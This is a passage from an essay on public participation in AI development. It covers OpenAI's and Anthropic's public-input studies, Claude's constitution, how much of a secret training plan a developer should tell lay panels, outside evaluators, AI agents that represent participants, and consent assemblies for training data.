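OpenAI's 2025 study is the best-documented attempt by a developer to revise its existing rules with public input. Those rules, called the Model Spec, describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave and serve much the same purpose as Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that participants didn't have to read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking.

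An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The main disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If the researchers counted agreement over pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50%. As OpenAI points out, the model that ranked the answers had also been trained on human preferences, so its agreement with people may come partly from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

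The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and checked whether the wording brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. This second method would not work for a million people, because no researcher could read all their responses.

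OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and risks that the participants had not considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. It adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It also warned that it was less likely to change the rules at the top of the Model Spec, which take priority over the others, so participants had more influence over the lower-priority rules, where less was at stake.

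OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views. It could have asked the same 1,000 people to vote on the new wording, which would have taken perhaps a week and dealt with the study's most obvious weakness.

OpenAI's later account, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, still mentions collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

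### 80,508 conversations

In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer. People answered in 70 languages, and Anthropic says in *What 81,000 people want from AI* that it believes this was the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, all 80,508 conversations took place within seven days, and people described what they wanted from AI, whether it had delivered, and what frightened them.

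Interviews let people raise topics that a questionnaire might leave out. One freelancer said Claude had helped them get a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. A developer could use such accounts before training its next model, while it is still deciding what the model should be for.

All 80,508 people used Claude and chose to take part, so the size of the sample adds less than it seems to. A random sample of humanity that large would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but this one would miss phone agents who refuse to use the technology that may replace them, however long the study ran.

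Anthropic explains that researchers set the goals of a study and Claude then drafts the interview guide. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. Because the company's own model helped decide what people were asked and how their answers were interpreted, outsiders will find it hard to trust the totals. Anthropic could let an independent group sort a few hundred randomly chosen interviews by hand and publish how often it disagreed with Claude. Researchers have also suggested AI agents that would speak for participants, which would require even more trust.

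Anthropic learned from the interviews what its users hoped for and feared, but it did not ask them to weigh in on a decision, and it had not said beforehand which plan might change as a result.

### Engaged California

California built its programme in two stages. The first was a questionnaire, open to anyone from 7 May to 2 July 2026, about how AI was affecting people's work. The state promised to follow it with live discussions for a smaller group that would reflect its workforce (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). A lottery would choose this group from people who had volunteered (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you on AI*). The second stage was therefore somewhat closer to a citizens' assembly than the first, though it still drew only on volunteers.

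The state used AI to sort the comments and help turn them into recommendations, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports a total of 2,700 participants across the surveys and discussions, or about one Californian in 14,000, which is few enough that people could have done this work by hand.

The Office of Data and Innovation promised that the programme was "not just another comment box that disappears into the void". *California's 'digital democracy' initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports an official's statement that the state would use the responses to develop an action plan on AI. It is too soon to know whether it will. When the governor's office published the results in October, it linked them to a framework that included the state's law on frontier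 AI, but that law dated from 2025, so it can't have been a response to them. Governor Newsom also leaves office in January 2027, so a successor who did not make these promises will decide what to do with the recommendations.

An earlier pilot, after the Los Angeles fires, produced 19 recommendations for the government. The state could make the new programme much easier to judge by publishing the recommendations on AI and marking each as adopted, rejected or still under discussion.

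### Who wrote Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. The 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. The new one is about 80 pages long and explains Anthropic's reasons. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the new constitution names Claude as its main audience.

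Landemore objects that a small team inside Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution. The team got feedback from Claude and a few outside experts but did not consult Claude's tens of millions of users. Anthropic showed in 2023 that it could consult the public, and Landemore thinks it now lacks only the will. She wants the company to let the people affected by the constitution take part in its next revision.

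Anthropic's own account of writing the document is similar. The company said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and would probably consult more experts on future versions. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) confirms helping to write the document as an Anthropic employee, but speaks personally and not for the company.

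Writing the constitution this way is defensible. A crowd voting on 275 short statements can't produce 80 pages of connected argument, and the 2023 method offered no way to resolve conflicts between principles. Much of the new document explains how Claude should weigh competing considerations. It would probably have been worse if Anthropic had assembled it from the most popular sentences.

But the public can influence a document without writing it. Anthropic could pick ten questions on which the writers disagreed, such as when Claude should refuse an instruction from the company that employs it, and put them to a panel with examples of each answer. The writers would then draft the text to fit the panel's decisions, much as parliamentary lawyers draft bills for politicians.

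Critics also object to the power that Anthropic keeps over the document once it is written. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay from the week after publication, praises the document but argues that it is not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. Public input into the text would leave those powers with Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, which might limit them if the company could not overrule it.

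Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies that he is hostile to democracy. In November 2026, responding to claims that he wanted to surrender human decisions to machines, he wrote that AI needs "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replies that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that could replace people, and nobody would if given the chance. A few days later Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, reported that Amodei admitted "no one" had elected him and argued against letting voters decide AI's future.

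These positions are consistent if Amodei wants elected governments to set the rules and companies to make the decisions within them, which is close to Himmelreich's view. But few such rules exist yet, so for now the companies decide almost everything. In a 2026 survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

### Moving online methods earlier

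None of these programmes asked people whether a developer should train a particular model, what it should be for, which data should go into it, or what staff could do with it before release. Meta's forums discussed how long chatbots should keep users' data, but not whether developers should train on it. Californians gave their views on how companies should build AI in general, not on a specific plan. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their work did not address public input into a company's organisational decisions, and they worry that their method could distract from it.

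Online methods would suit some of those decisions well. A developer could run a survey like OpenAI's before pretraining as easily as before release, and use the ranked worries to decide which skills to avoid. If people most feared that the call centre model would talk them out of complaints, the developer could leave sales and persuasion scripts out of the training data and set a test for that skill in advance.

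Polis would also work for questions about data, because people can accept one source and reject another. Participants could vote separately on using recordings of phone agents, letters of complaint and posts from medical forums. They would have to vote before pretraining, because removing a source afterwards is expensive.

The rule is a much worse fit for the decision to build. Suppose 55% of both groups agree that the developer should build the call centre model, and 35% of both agree that it should not. The two statements score about 0.30 and 0.12, both far below Anthropic's cut-off, so a constitution made from the winning statements would not cover the main question. The rule is good at finding principles that almost everyone can accept, but a developer has to either train the model or not. A plain vote would at least give a result, although seven minutes is very little time to weigh thousands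 of jobs against shorter queues.

For that decision, an online stage is more useful as preparation for a panel. The developer could open it in April, while the organiser is still recruiting, and ask for the best reasons for and against building the model, and any alternatives. Anthropic's interviews took a week and California's questionnaire took eight weeks, so the results could be ready for the panel's first weekend in June. The organiser should give the members the arguments people disagreed on as well as those they shared, and show how the phone agents voted.

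## Deciding what to tell participants when the plans are secret

A panel can judge only what the developer tells it about the plan, and companies guard their plans closely before training. Rivals would like to know when the run starts and what data it uses, and thieves would like to know where the company will store the weights. But if the developer tells the call centre panel only what is already on its website, the members won't know enough to respond intelligently. English law would require a public body consulting them to give them enough information to do so. How much the developer has to reveal depends on why it wants to keep the plan secret.

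### Four reasons for secrecy

Commercial advantage is usually the weakest reason for secrecy. A rival that heard about the call centre model early enough could bring out its own first or sign up the same customers. That would hurt the developer and its shareholders, but the information loses most of its value once the model is on sale. Companies can also call a fact confidential when it is merely embarrassing.

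Security is a better reason for secrecy, but it justifies withholding less. A thief would benefit from knowing which staff can copy the weights and which weaknesses the company hasn't fixed yet. A lay panel has almost no use for either fact, though it needs to know how bad a theft would be.

Some knowledge can do harm no matter who has it, and it may stay dangerous for decades. If a developer's current model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer can tell the panel so without explaining how to make one.

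When national security is involved, the secret may belong to a government. An intelligence agency might want early access to the model, or forbid the developer to mention it. The developer then can't choose to be open, but it can tell the panel that there is something it isn't allowed to discuss, unless the agency forbids that too.

For the call centre model, the developer could divide the information like this:

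| Reason for secrecy | What the panel needs to know | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | What the model is for, roughly how many jobs it could replace, whether the data includes recordings of phone agents, when the chip order becomes binding | Prices, customers' names, the model's technical design |
| Security of the weights | What a thief could do with the model, whether an outside expert thinks the protection is good enough | Who has access, which weaknesses remain |
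| Dangerous knowledge | What kind of harm the model could help with, how likely and how serious it is, what the developer will leave out of the data | The methods themselves, the detailed test questions |
| National security | Whether a government will use or restrict the model, and for what general purpose | Operations, targets, the agency's own systems |

A simple way to decide whether to tell members something is to ask whether it might change a reasonable member's vote. Nobody would switch sides on learning that the run used 90,000 chips instead of 100,000, but several might on learning that the developer needed the agents' own recordings to make a model good enough to replace them. The oversight committee should apply this test, because the developer would be tempted to dismiss every awkward fact as irrelevant.

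### Belfield's scheme

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, where appropriate "before and during training", and to be open about how they did it. They could withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or if the commercial secrets it revealed would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were still supposed to share that information with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) considers what companies could tell each audience.

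The paper lists eight kinds of information:

- when training will start and end
- how much computing it will use
- what is in the pretraining data
- what the model will probably be able to do, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them
- how the company protects them
- who will test the model, with how much time and support

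Belfield expects little resistance to naming the testers, since companies already publish their names after training. The public would learn whether the company considers its security sufficient, and the government would learn the details, including which of five standard security levels the company has reached.

For most of the other items, Belfield describes the benefits and harms of publication but doesn't say which are greater. For example, rivals could use the training dates to time their own releases, but schools, job centres and retraining providers could use them to prepare, and a phone agent could use them when deciding whether to start a two-year course. Companies say their data is commercially sensitive because rivals may not have it. Belfield adds that some critics say openness could also expose copyrighted material and help people sue.

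Companies already hold all this information, so sharing it would take little extra work. Governments could also check some items against others. Suppose a developer declares that it will run 100,000 chips for 90 days, with each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run will use roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer has declared a tenth of that total, either the figure is wrong or the developer is planning to use the other chips for something else. The amount of data and the expected capability should also fit the total, though less exactly.

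A developer may gain little by refusing to tell a panel where it will train the model, because anyone could look up the location. Belfield points out that the largest computing clusters are increasingly obvious, and that satellite images can show their power plants.

The scheme has two audiences, the public and trusted actors, and a lay panel fits neither. Its members can sign a confidentiality agreement and spend a day being briefed, which the public can't, but they have no power to inspect anything. People also differ in whom they trust. A phone agent in Manila has little reason to assume that the developer's home government will protect Filipino jobs. Belfield focuses on informing people and doesn't say what they could do if they disliked what they learned.

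### Thompson's argument about secrets

The developer shouldn't decide alone what stays secret. Governments have faced these decisions for much longer. In *Democratic Secrecy*, an essay first published in 1999, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2004) noted that American officials created more than three and a half million new secrets a year.

Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, sets out Thompson's argument that a democracy seems to have to choose between accountability and policies that depend on secrecy. Citizens need to know what their leaders are doing in order to hold them to account, but some policies work badly, or not at all, once they are public. For example, if the police announced where they would check for drunk drivers, those drivers would take another road.

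Thompson's solution, called second-order publicity, is to debate the use of secrecy in public. The police can keep the locations secret as long as people have openly debated whether the police should run secret checks at all. A secret is justified only if it helps democratic discussion of a policy's merits, and only if citizens and their accountable representatives can debate whether it does.

This rules out secrets that people don't know exist. Thompson and the political theorist Amy Gutmann call these deep secrets. A secret is shallow, in their terms, when people know that someone is withholding information but not what it is. A training run that the company has never mentioned is a deep secret. If the company announces the run but withholds its list of data sources, the list is a shallow secret.

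Under Thompson's argument, the developer of the call centre model would have to publish a list of the kinds of information it is withholding, with a reason for each and a date when the secrecy ends. The panel could debate the list at its first meeting. It might accept that customers' names should stay secret but insist on hearing about the recordings. If the developer still refused, the members could decline to answer the question and explain why in their report.

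Thompson recognised two kinds of case in which second-order publicity fails. In the first, the controversial detail is specific to the case, nobody can reveal it without ruining the policy, and the effects are irreversible. A general debate about whether companies may keep their data secret does little to help an agent who doesn't know that the data include her voice. In the second, even a general discussion reveals too much. If a developer asks whether it may keep quiet about its model's ability to break a widely used code, the question itself alerts spy agencies to that ability.

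For these cases, Thompson could suggest only private review of the policy by trusted representatives or public debate about it in general terms. He conceded that neither usually provides enough accountability. Chinen adds that general debates about national security are easy to manipulate because they are vague.

Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, raises the more basic objection that only the people who hold a secret have the information to estimate how much harm disclosing it would do. Any rule that lets them withhold harmful details therefore relies on the good faith of the people it is meant to check. Sagar writes that over half a century, American officials repeatedly refused to release even the most general information about the intelligence budget, saying it would reveal "sources and methods". A developer could just as easily reject a panel's questions by citing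 "competitive harm" each time.

*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) defends shallow state secrets by arguing that voters authorise a democratic state to make decisions within agreed limits, and don't need to know about each decision for it to be legitimate. Voters have not given an AI developer that authority. It has ordinary legal rights to its trade secrets, but if it wants to use a panel's approval to justify putting other people at risk, it can't also claim a democratic right to hide the risk from the panel.

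### Salt water in Alameda

In spring 2024, researchers from the University of Washington and their partners tested a saltwater mist sprayer on the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. Similar droplets might one day brighten clouds over the sea so that they reflect more sunlight and cool the planet, but critics fear this could disrupt the weather.

According to CBS News, the mayor, Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft, said the city's only advance notice came from the museum, which said a partner would be doing climate science, "misting down the length of our Flight Deck". She learned what this meant from *The New York Times*. Scientific American's *Geoengineering Test Quietly Launches Salt Crystals into Atmosphere* reported that the organisers had not widely announced the test because they wanted to avoid a public backlash. *California city votes to block solar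 geoengineering experiment* (Begert, 2024) reported that the organisers also believed they needed no permits.

The team sprayed on six days in March and April, for less than three minutes each time, according to the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*. In early May the city asked the team to stop, because the museum's lease did not allow the experiment. The city hired experts, who found "little to no risk" to residents or wildlife, but the council voted unanimously to end the experiment.

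The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) lists the council's concerns. The researchers had not notified the city or the public, or approached the air and water regulators. Councillors also wanted more analysis of the health effects, and disliked how close the experiment was to the public, especially young people. Councillor Malia Vella complained that even considering the request rewarded the team for its lack of disclosure.

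A year later, *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* (Hiar, 2025) drew on more than 400 internal documents. Before a meeting with museum officials, someone on the team had texted, "I'd avoid scaring them overly." A publicist had told the researchers not to mention Alameda to a visiting radio reporter, though the broadcaster said the researchers did discuss it with her. The documents also included a 2023 research plan for a test over 3,900 square miles of ocean, to follow if the Alameda test succeeded.

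Sarah Doherty, the programme's director, told SRM360 in *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* (2025) that the team had been too cautious and had waited too long to tell the public about its work. But she denied that the team was working towards the larger test and described the plans as theoretical. The researchers had also discussed possible ocean experiments in scientific papers, so this part of their work was not completely secret.

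The secrecy set the project back. A test that was meant to run for months ended after about 20 minutes of spraying. Ten days after the council meeting, Doherty wrote to colleagues that access to federal aircraft "isn't going to happen any time soon". Because the team had kept quiet about something the city's own experts considered harmless, people had reason to wonder what else it was hiding. At the council meeting, Ashcraft wanted to know where the technology was leading, which the researchers could have explained months earlier.

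We can't tell from this case whether openness would have saved the experiment. The council had several objections, and some residents opposed this kind of research on principle, so an early announcement might only have brought an earlier refusal. Other projects provide some indirect evidence. In 2021 Harvard cancelled a related experiment in Sweden after Indigenous people and environmentalists accused it of sidelining them. Researchers who involved local people beforehand have worked on clouds over the Great Barrier Reef and on thickening sea ice in northern Canada. But the people near those projects also had something to gain, because they want to keep their reef and their ice. And successfully concealed tests go unreported, so the known cases make concealment look riskier than it is.

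Alameda could stop the work because it was the museum's landlord. Very few outsiders can stop a training run, so a developer that conceals a run may lose people's trust and still finish the model.

David Keith, who helped lead the cancelled Harvard project, thinks scientists would never research controversial topics if they needed large-scale consensus first. He may be right, but the council had a much smaller complaint. The researchers could have addressed it by sending the council a plain description of the experiment in January, even if many residents still disagreed with them.

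### Asking about a class of systems

The simplest way to avoid revealing a secret plan is to ask a more general question. The developer could ask a panel whether any company should train a model that can do most phone work, and on what conditions. The members wouldn't need to know when this developer planned to start or which customers it had signed. A consultation on a capability threshold also avoids revealing the plan, and a panel can hold it in public.

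The conditions have to be specific, though. "No company should train on recordings of agents without asking them" would clearly exclude some plans. The panel may also miss the details that matter most in a particular case, as in Thompson's first kind of failure. It might approve phone models in general without having imagined one that could talk callers out of their complaints.

### Panels that keep secrets

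A developer could instead show a panel the real plan and ask the members to promise not to repeat it. Trial jurors keep their deliberations private, so ordinary people can do this. But the risk of a leak grows with the size of the panel. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 14% for a panel of 15, 33% for a panel of 40 and 63% for an assembly of 100.

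The promise of secrecy would be hardest for the people with the most to lose. A phone agent on the panel might learn in June that the developer hopes to replace most of her colleagues, and have to work beside them all summer without telling them. She also couldn't ask them what they thought of the plan, which would make her less useful to the panel.

Another problem with a secret panel is that it sees only what the developer chooses to show it, and nobody outside can tell whether it saw enough. Committees that oversee intelligence services have a similar problem. Sagar reports that most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee learned about President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping programme from the news.

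*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* collects some remedies from research on such committees. Opponents of the government should have seats, a small committee should be able to pass information to a second group, and committees need the power to demand documents. A developer could apply these remedies by giving a union a seat on its panel and letting the panel refer worrying documents to an outside body, such as a regulator. It could also give the panel a contractual right to demand documents, with an arbitrator to settle disputes over what the panel may see.

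Sagar thinks such reforms can't solve the basic difficulty, which is that the public has no good way to know whether overseers who work in secret are doing their job well. If a confidential panel approved the call centre model, the directors would have better advice, but the other workers would have only the company's word that people like them had looked at the plan.

### Evaluators who see inside

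Experts could also go into the company and report to a panel that meets in public. The panel's members would write the questions, such as "Will the pretraining data contain recordings of phone agents?" or "Could the company still cancel the chips?" The experts would examine the plans, contracts and data, then answer without publishing the files.

Two developers have recently given independent evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded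 assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements would need some changes before a lay panel could rely on them. If the developer redacts the paragraph about recordings, the report may sound reassuring because the worrying part is missing. The evaluators should always be free to say whether the missing passages would make a reader more concerned. Delays also need a limit. The call centre panel finishes in July and the chip order becomes binding on 1 September, so a report in October would come too late for both.

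Independence is harder to arrange because, as Landemore and Tang objected, the developer hires the evaluators. Evaluators who want to be hired again have a reason to soften their criticism. The panel could instead choose the evaluators from a list of qualified organisations, with the fee paid in advance to the independent organiser.

The public question and the private inspection work well together. A panel first decides in public which kinds of phone model it would accept and on what conditions. The evaluators then inspect the secret plan and report whether it meets those conditions. The developer's rivals learn very little, and the panel members don't have to keep any secrets.

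### Publishing later

A developer can also withhold information now and publish it once it is harmless, which works well for commercial secrets. The developer could promise to release the full plan and its answers to the panel when the model goes on sale, or 18 months after the panel reports, whichever comes first. The promise needs the second date because the developer might cancel the model or use it only internally.

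Delayed disclosure suits the other reasons for secrecy less well. Sagar traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought that publicity usually became harmless in time, but made an exception for defence and foreign relations. A recipe for a pathogen never becomes safe to publish. Governments also tend to wait too long. Chinen notes that officials may declassify papers decades after anyone could have used them to hold a leader to account, and the call centre staff would have retired by then.

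Officials have also destroyed documents before investigators could read them, as Sagar recalls from the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. A developer can easily guard against the suspicion that it has tampered with its plan by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file on the day the panel meets. The hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file. If the file has been properly prepared, nobody can work out its contents from the string. When the developer releases the plan, anyone can run the same program, and if even a comma has changed, the strings won't match. A match proves that the file is the same one, but not that the plan was complete or true.

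Late publication lets people judge the developer's honesty, which may make the developer more careful, but it comes too late for them to influence the model, which the developer will already have trained.

### AI agents that deliberate for people

A newer idea is to share the secret plans with AI agents that represent members of the public. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a Google DeepMind study published in November, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that each represent one person in a discussion. They suggest that such agents could contribute to decisions that depend on private information, which companies and governments can't readily share with the public.

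In the main experiment, 746 Americans took part in three processes, in random order. Each process divided a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. In one, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf with four other agents, while another AI drafted the budget. In another, the participant joined the discussion directly. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

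When people compared all three, they liked the direct discussion best, giving it an average of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

The headline 68% comes from a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. Direct discussion beat the single AI by 0.38 standard deviations and the agents beat it by 0.26, which is 68% of 0.38. The agents improved on the single AI on every measure, but the study's two other measures of satisfaction gave lower figures. The agents recovered a little over half of the gap on the side-by-side comparison and about 40% on ratings that people gave during the discussions.

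Participants in the "direct discussion" also talked to four AI agents. Nobody deliberated with other people, so the study doesn't show how agents compare with a lay panel. Participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans. They changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, slightly less than the 15.4 points when they took part directly. People who leave after the interview have less chance to change their minds.

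The researchers also ran almost 6,000 discussions among agents that represented simulated people. An agent had more influence on the budget if its person told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative, if it spoke later, or if it ran on a particular company's model. People who knew this could get more than their share. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. If the developer of the call centre model supplied the agents, its own software would represent the people it wanted to replace.

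None of the discussions used confidential information, as Anthis and colleagues acknowledge, so the study didn't test agents on secret plans. Suppose a phone worker's agent reads such a plan and finds that the developer will train on her calls. It can't ask her about this without revealing the secret, so it has to guess from an interview in which she may never have mentioned recordings. The interviewer could ask her in advance about recordings and 50 other possibilities, but that would be a survey about classes of systems, and an evaluator could apply her answers without an agent.

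She also couldn't check what the agent had said on her behalf until the developer published the discussion. Participants in the study could judge whether their agents had represented them accurately, and generally thought they had. A developer could test whether this also holds for confidential plans without exposing a current one. It could give agents the old plan for a model it has already released, let them deliberate, then show the plan to the people they represented and ask whether they would have argued the same way.

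## Asking for consent instead of advice

A developer that asks for consent instead of advice has to stop if the answer is no. Few companies would agree to that on a $200 million project, and it isn't clear who could consent on behalf of the millions of people a frontier model may affect.

### What valid consent requires

Consent permits someone to do something that would otherwise wrong you. A surgeon who operates on you without it, for example, is usually committing assault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a patient's consent counts only if the patient is capable of deciding, has the relevant information and agrees voluntarily. Consent also covers only a particular act, so a patient who agrees to a cancer examination has not agreed to whatever else the doctor might find useful. Patients can change their minds even after agreeing several times, and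 a patient who knows no medicine can refuse a treatment that every doctor recommends.

The developer of the call centre model would struggle to meet this standard with even one phone agent. The developer doesn't know everything the model will be able to do, so it couldn't tell her. If the request came through her employer, she might agree for fear of losing her job. Consent to "a general-purpose model" would cover thousands of uses, most of which nobody has thought of yet. She could withdraw her recordings before training, but not reliably afterwards.

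Getting consent from everyone the model may affect is not feasible. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, and concludes that informed consent couldn't govern it as it governs experiments on patients. Nobody can identify all the people affected, some of the risks are unknown, and each person would have a veto however large the benefits to everyone else. If each of 1,000 people had a 99% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 1 in 23,000.

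In medicine, each person can have a veto because a patient who refuses a drug mostly affects herself. Some risks from technology can also be refused individually, such as Van de Poel's example of nanoparticles in sunscreen, which people can avoid by buying another brand. But people living near a nuclear power station can't opt out of a meltdown. Likewise, refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect you from the consequences if someone steals its weights and uses them to build a weapon.

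### Consent on someone else's behalf

A developer that can't ask everyone might appeal to what philosophers call hypothetical consent, the consent people would give if asked. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger relies on it. Hypothetical consent is easy to abuse, because a developer can always claim that any reasonable person would want a benefit such as shorter queues. It also carries little weight when someone is able to answer and refuses.

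A lay panel provides evidence of hypothetical consent. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen people accept the call centre model after several weekends of study, most of the country would probably accept it after doing the same. The directors should want to know that, but the country hasn't agreed to anything. A surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses, even if 80% of a sample of patients would accept the operation.

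Collective consent replaces each individual's consent with a group's. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that theorists have appealed to the consent of a majority of someone's fellow citizens, and even of their ancestors. For engineering projects, the ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed that a group could consent as a proxy for many people with similar interests and exposure to risk. Van de Poel objects that they left it unclear whether the group has to be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would let one member block a project that would benefit everyone else, but van de Poel doubts that a majority's agreement still counts as informed consent.

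Van de Poel would instead require approval by "democratically legitimized bodies", and calls this a form of collective consent. Because a majority could still sacrifice a few people for the common good, van de Poel adds protections for individuals. They should have a say in how the experiment runs and be able to withdraw from it. Vulnerable people should be left out of the experiment, receive extra protection, or benefit particularly from it. Anyone who suffers irreversible harm should receive compensation.

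Citizens who lose a vote usually have to accept the result because they belong to the same state, had an equal vote and can try to reverse the decision at the next election. Union members who dislike a pay deal are in a similar position, and they also chose to join. A phone agent who objects to the call centre model has no such relationship with 100 strangers whom an organiser picked by lottery. The lottery gives them no authority over her, even though it makes them similar to the public.

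Whether a developer needs consent also depends on what people would be consenting to. A baker doesn't need a rival's consent to open a shop across the street, even if the rival may go out of business. By the same reasoning, phone agents have no right to stop a developer from competing with them, and a refusal by the workers' panel shouldn't be enough to end the project. A refusal is still a strong reason for the directors to change the plan or offer better terms. The agents' claim is much stronger if the developer wants to train the model on recordings of their voices. In that case, the developer should ask each agent for consent and leave out the recordings of anyone who refuses.

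People have a right not to face a substantial risk of death for someone else's profit, but they can't each have a separate veto over a risk they all share. The public should be able to refuse through a body with authority over everyone in the country, normally a legislature. Until a legislature has taken up the question, a developer can give its panel a veto by promising to stop if the panel says no. That veto is worth having, but the developer shouldn't describe the panel's approval as the public's consent.

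### The consent assembly

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for collective consent to the use of data. It begins with the problems of cookie banners. Most people click them away without reading, and they can't reach a stranger in the background of a photograph or cover a use invented ten years later. The paper proposes that a mini-public, which it calls a consent assembly, should decide for everyone. The proposal is an exercise in speculative design, which imagines a future arrangement to see what it would require. The researchers invented the cases and verdicts and did not run an assembly.

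A regulator or a company starts the process with a written request that explains what it wants to do with the data, why, and the likely effects. The company may send people to argue its case, but Kyi and colleagues would have a neutral body run the assembly, such as a national data protection authority, perhaps with help from non-profits that specialise in privacy or deliberation. Organisers choose members by lottery with the usual quotas, and may add quotas for attitudes to privacy. Groups with particular concerns, such as children or people who use accessibility features, may get their own assembly.

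The members study the request, question experts and company staff, and try to negotiate terms. They consider one purpose at a time, such as advertising or the training of AI models, because a separate assembly for every company would be unmanageable. They can then

- accept the request without conditions
- accept it on conditions, for example that only certain companies may collect the data or that they delete it after a set period
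- reject it, in which case the company has to revise its proposal and put it to another assembly.

Kyi and colleagues suggest requiring at least 75% support for a decision. They took the figure from ordinary mini-publics, which often pass on only recommendations with that much support. In one study they cite, three-quarters of the policies that mini-publics proposed had more than 90% support. But members of mini-publics usually write their own proposals, and may be much less united about a company's request.

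A vote of 60 to 40 would neither give nor refuse consent under this rule, so the rule needs a default. That default should be no if "consent" is to mean anything. With that default, a 75% threshold protects the minority fairly well on the first attempt. If 70% of the public would accept a request after studying it, a random assembly of 100 would still reach 75 votes about one time in six.

The danger is that the company can keep asking until an assembly agrees. If it put much the same request to four new assemblies, it would have about an even chance of getting at least one yes. Kyi and colleagues require a revised proposal after a rejection, but the revision can be very slight. They also recommend choosing new members each time, so that the earlier assembly doesn't influence the later one. New members should at least hear why the previous ones refused, and the company should have to wait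 a year or so before it asks again.

Approval isn't permanent. When the technology or the law changes, organisers reconvene an assembly of the same kinds of people and add any newly affected groups.

The weakest part of the scheme is its treatment of refusals. Kyi and colleagues say that regulators and companies should explain why when they don't follow an assembly's recommendations, and should consider running the assembly again. That rule is reasonable for advice but not enough for consent. A patient's refusal still stands when the surgeon writes down a reason for operating anyway, and a company that can override an assembly in the same way is only consulting it.

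### Photographs for a generative model

In one of the two invented cases in *From Clicks to Consensus*, a start-up offers to pay several online platforms for the images their users have uploaded, so that it can train a model to generate new ones. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties", mostly without reading the terms. Many of the images show people who never had an account.

The platforms fear a legal and public row, so they request a consent assembly, and the data protection authority organises it. It surveys several thousand people and invites a random selection of those who have uploaded photographs and those who haven't. It also runs a separate assembly for women and racialised people, because of the harm AI systems have done to these groups. Members hear from the start-up, the platforms, and independent lawyers and engineers, and then refuse consent. Users couldn't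 have foreseen generative AI when they accepted the terms, so many members think the old agreement doesn't cover it. The companies may ask again about pictures people uploaded after learning about the technology.

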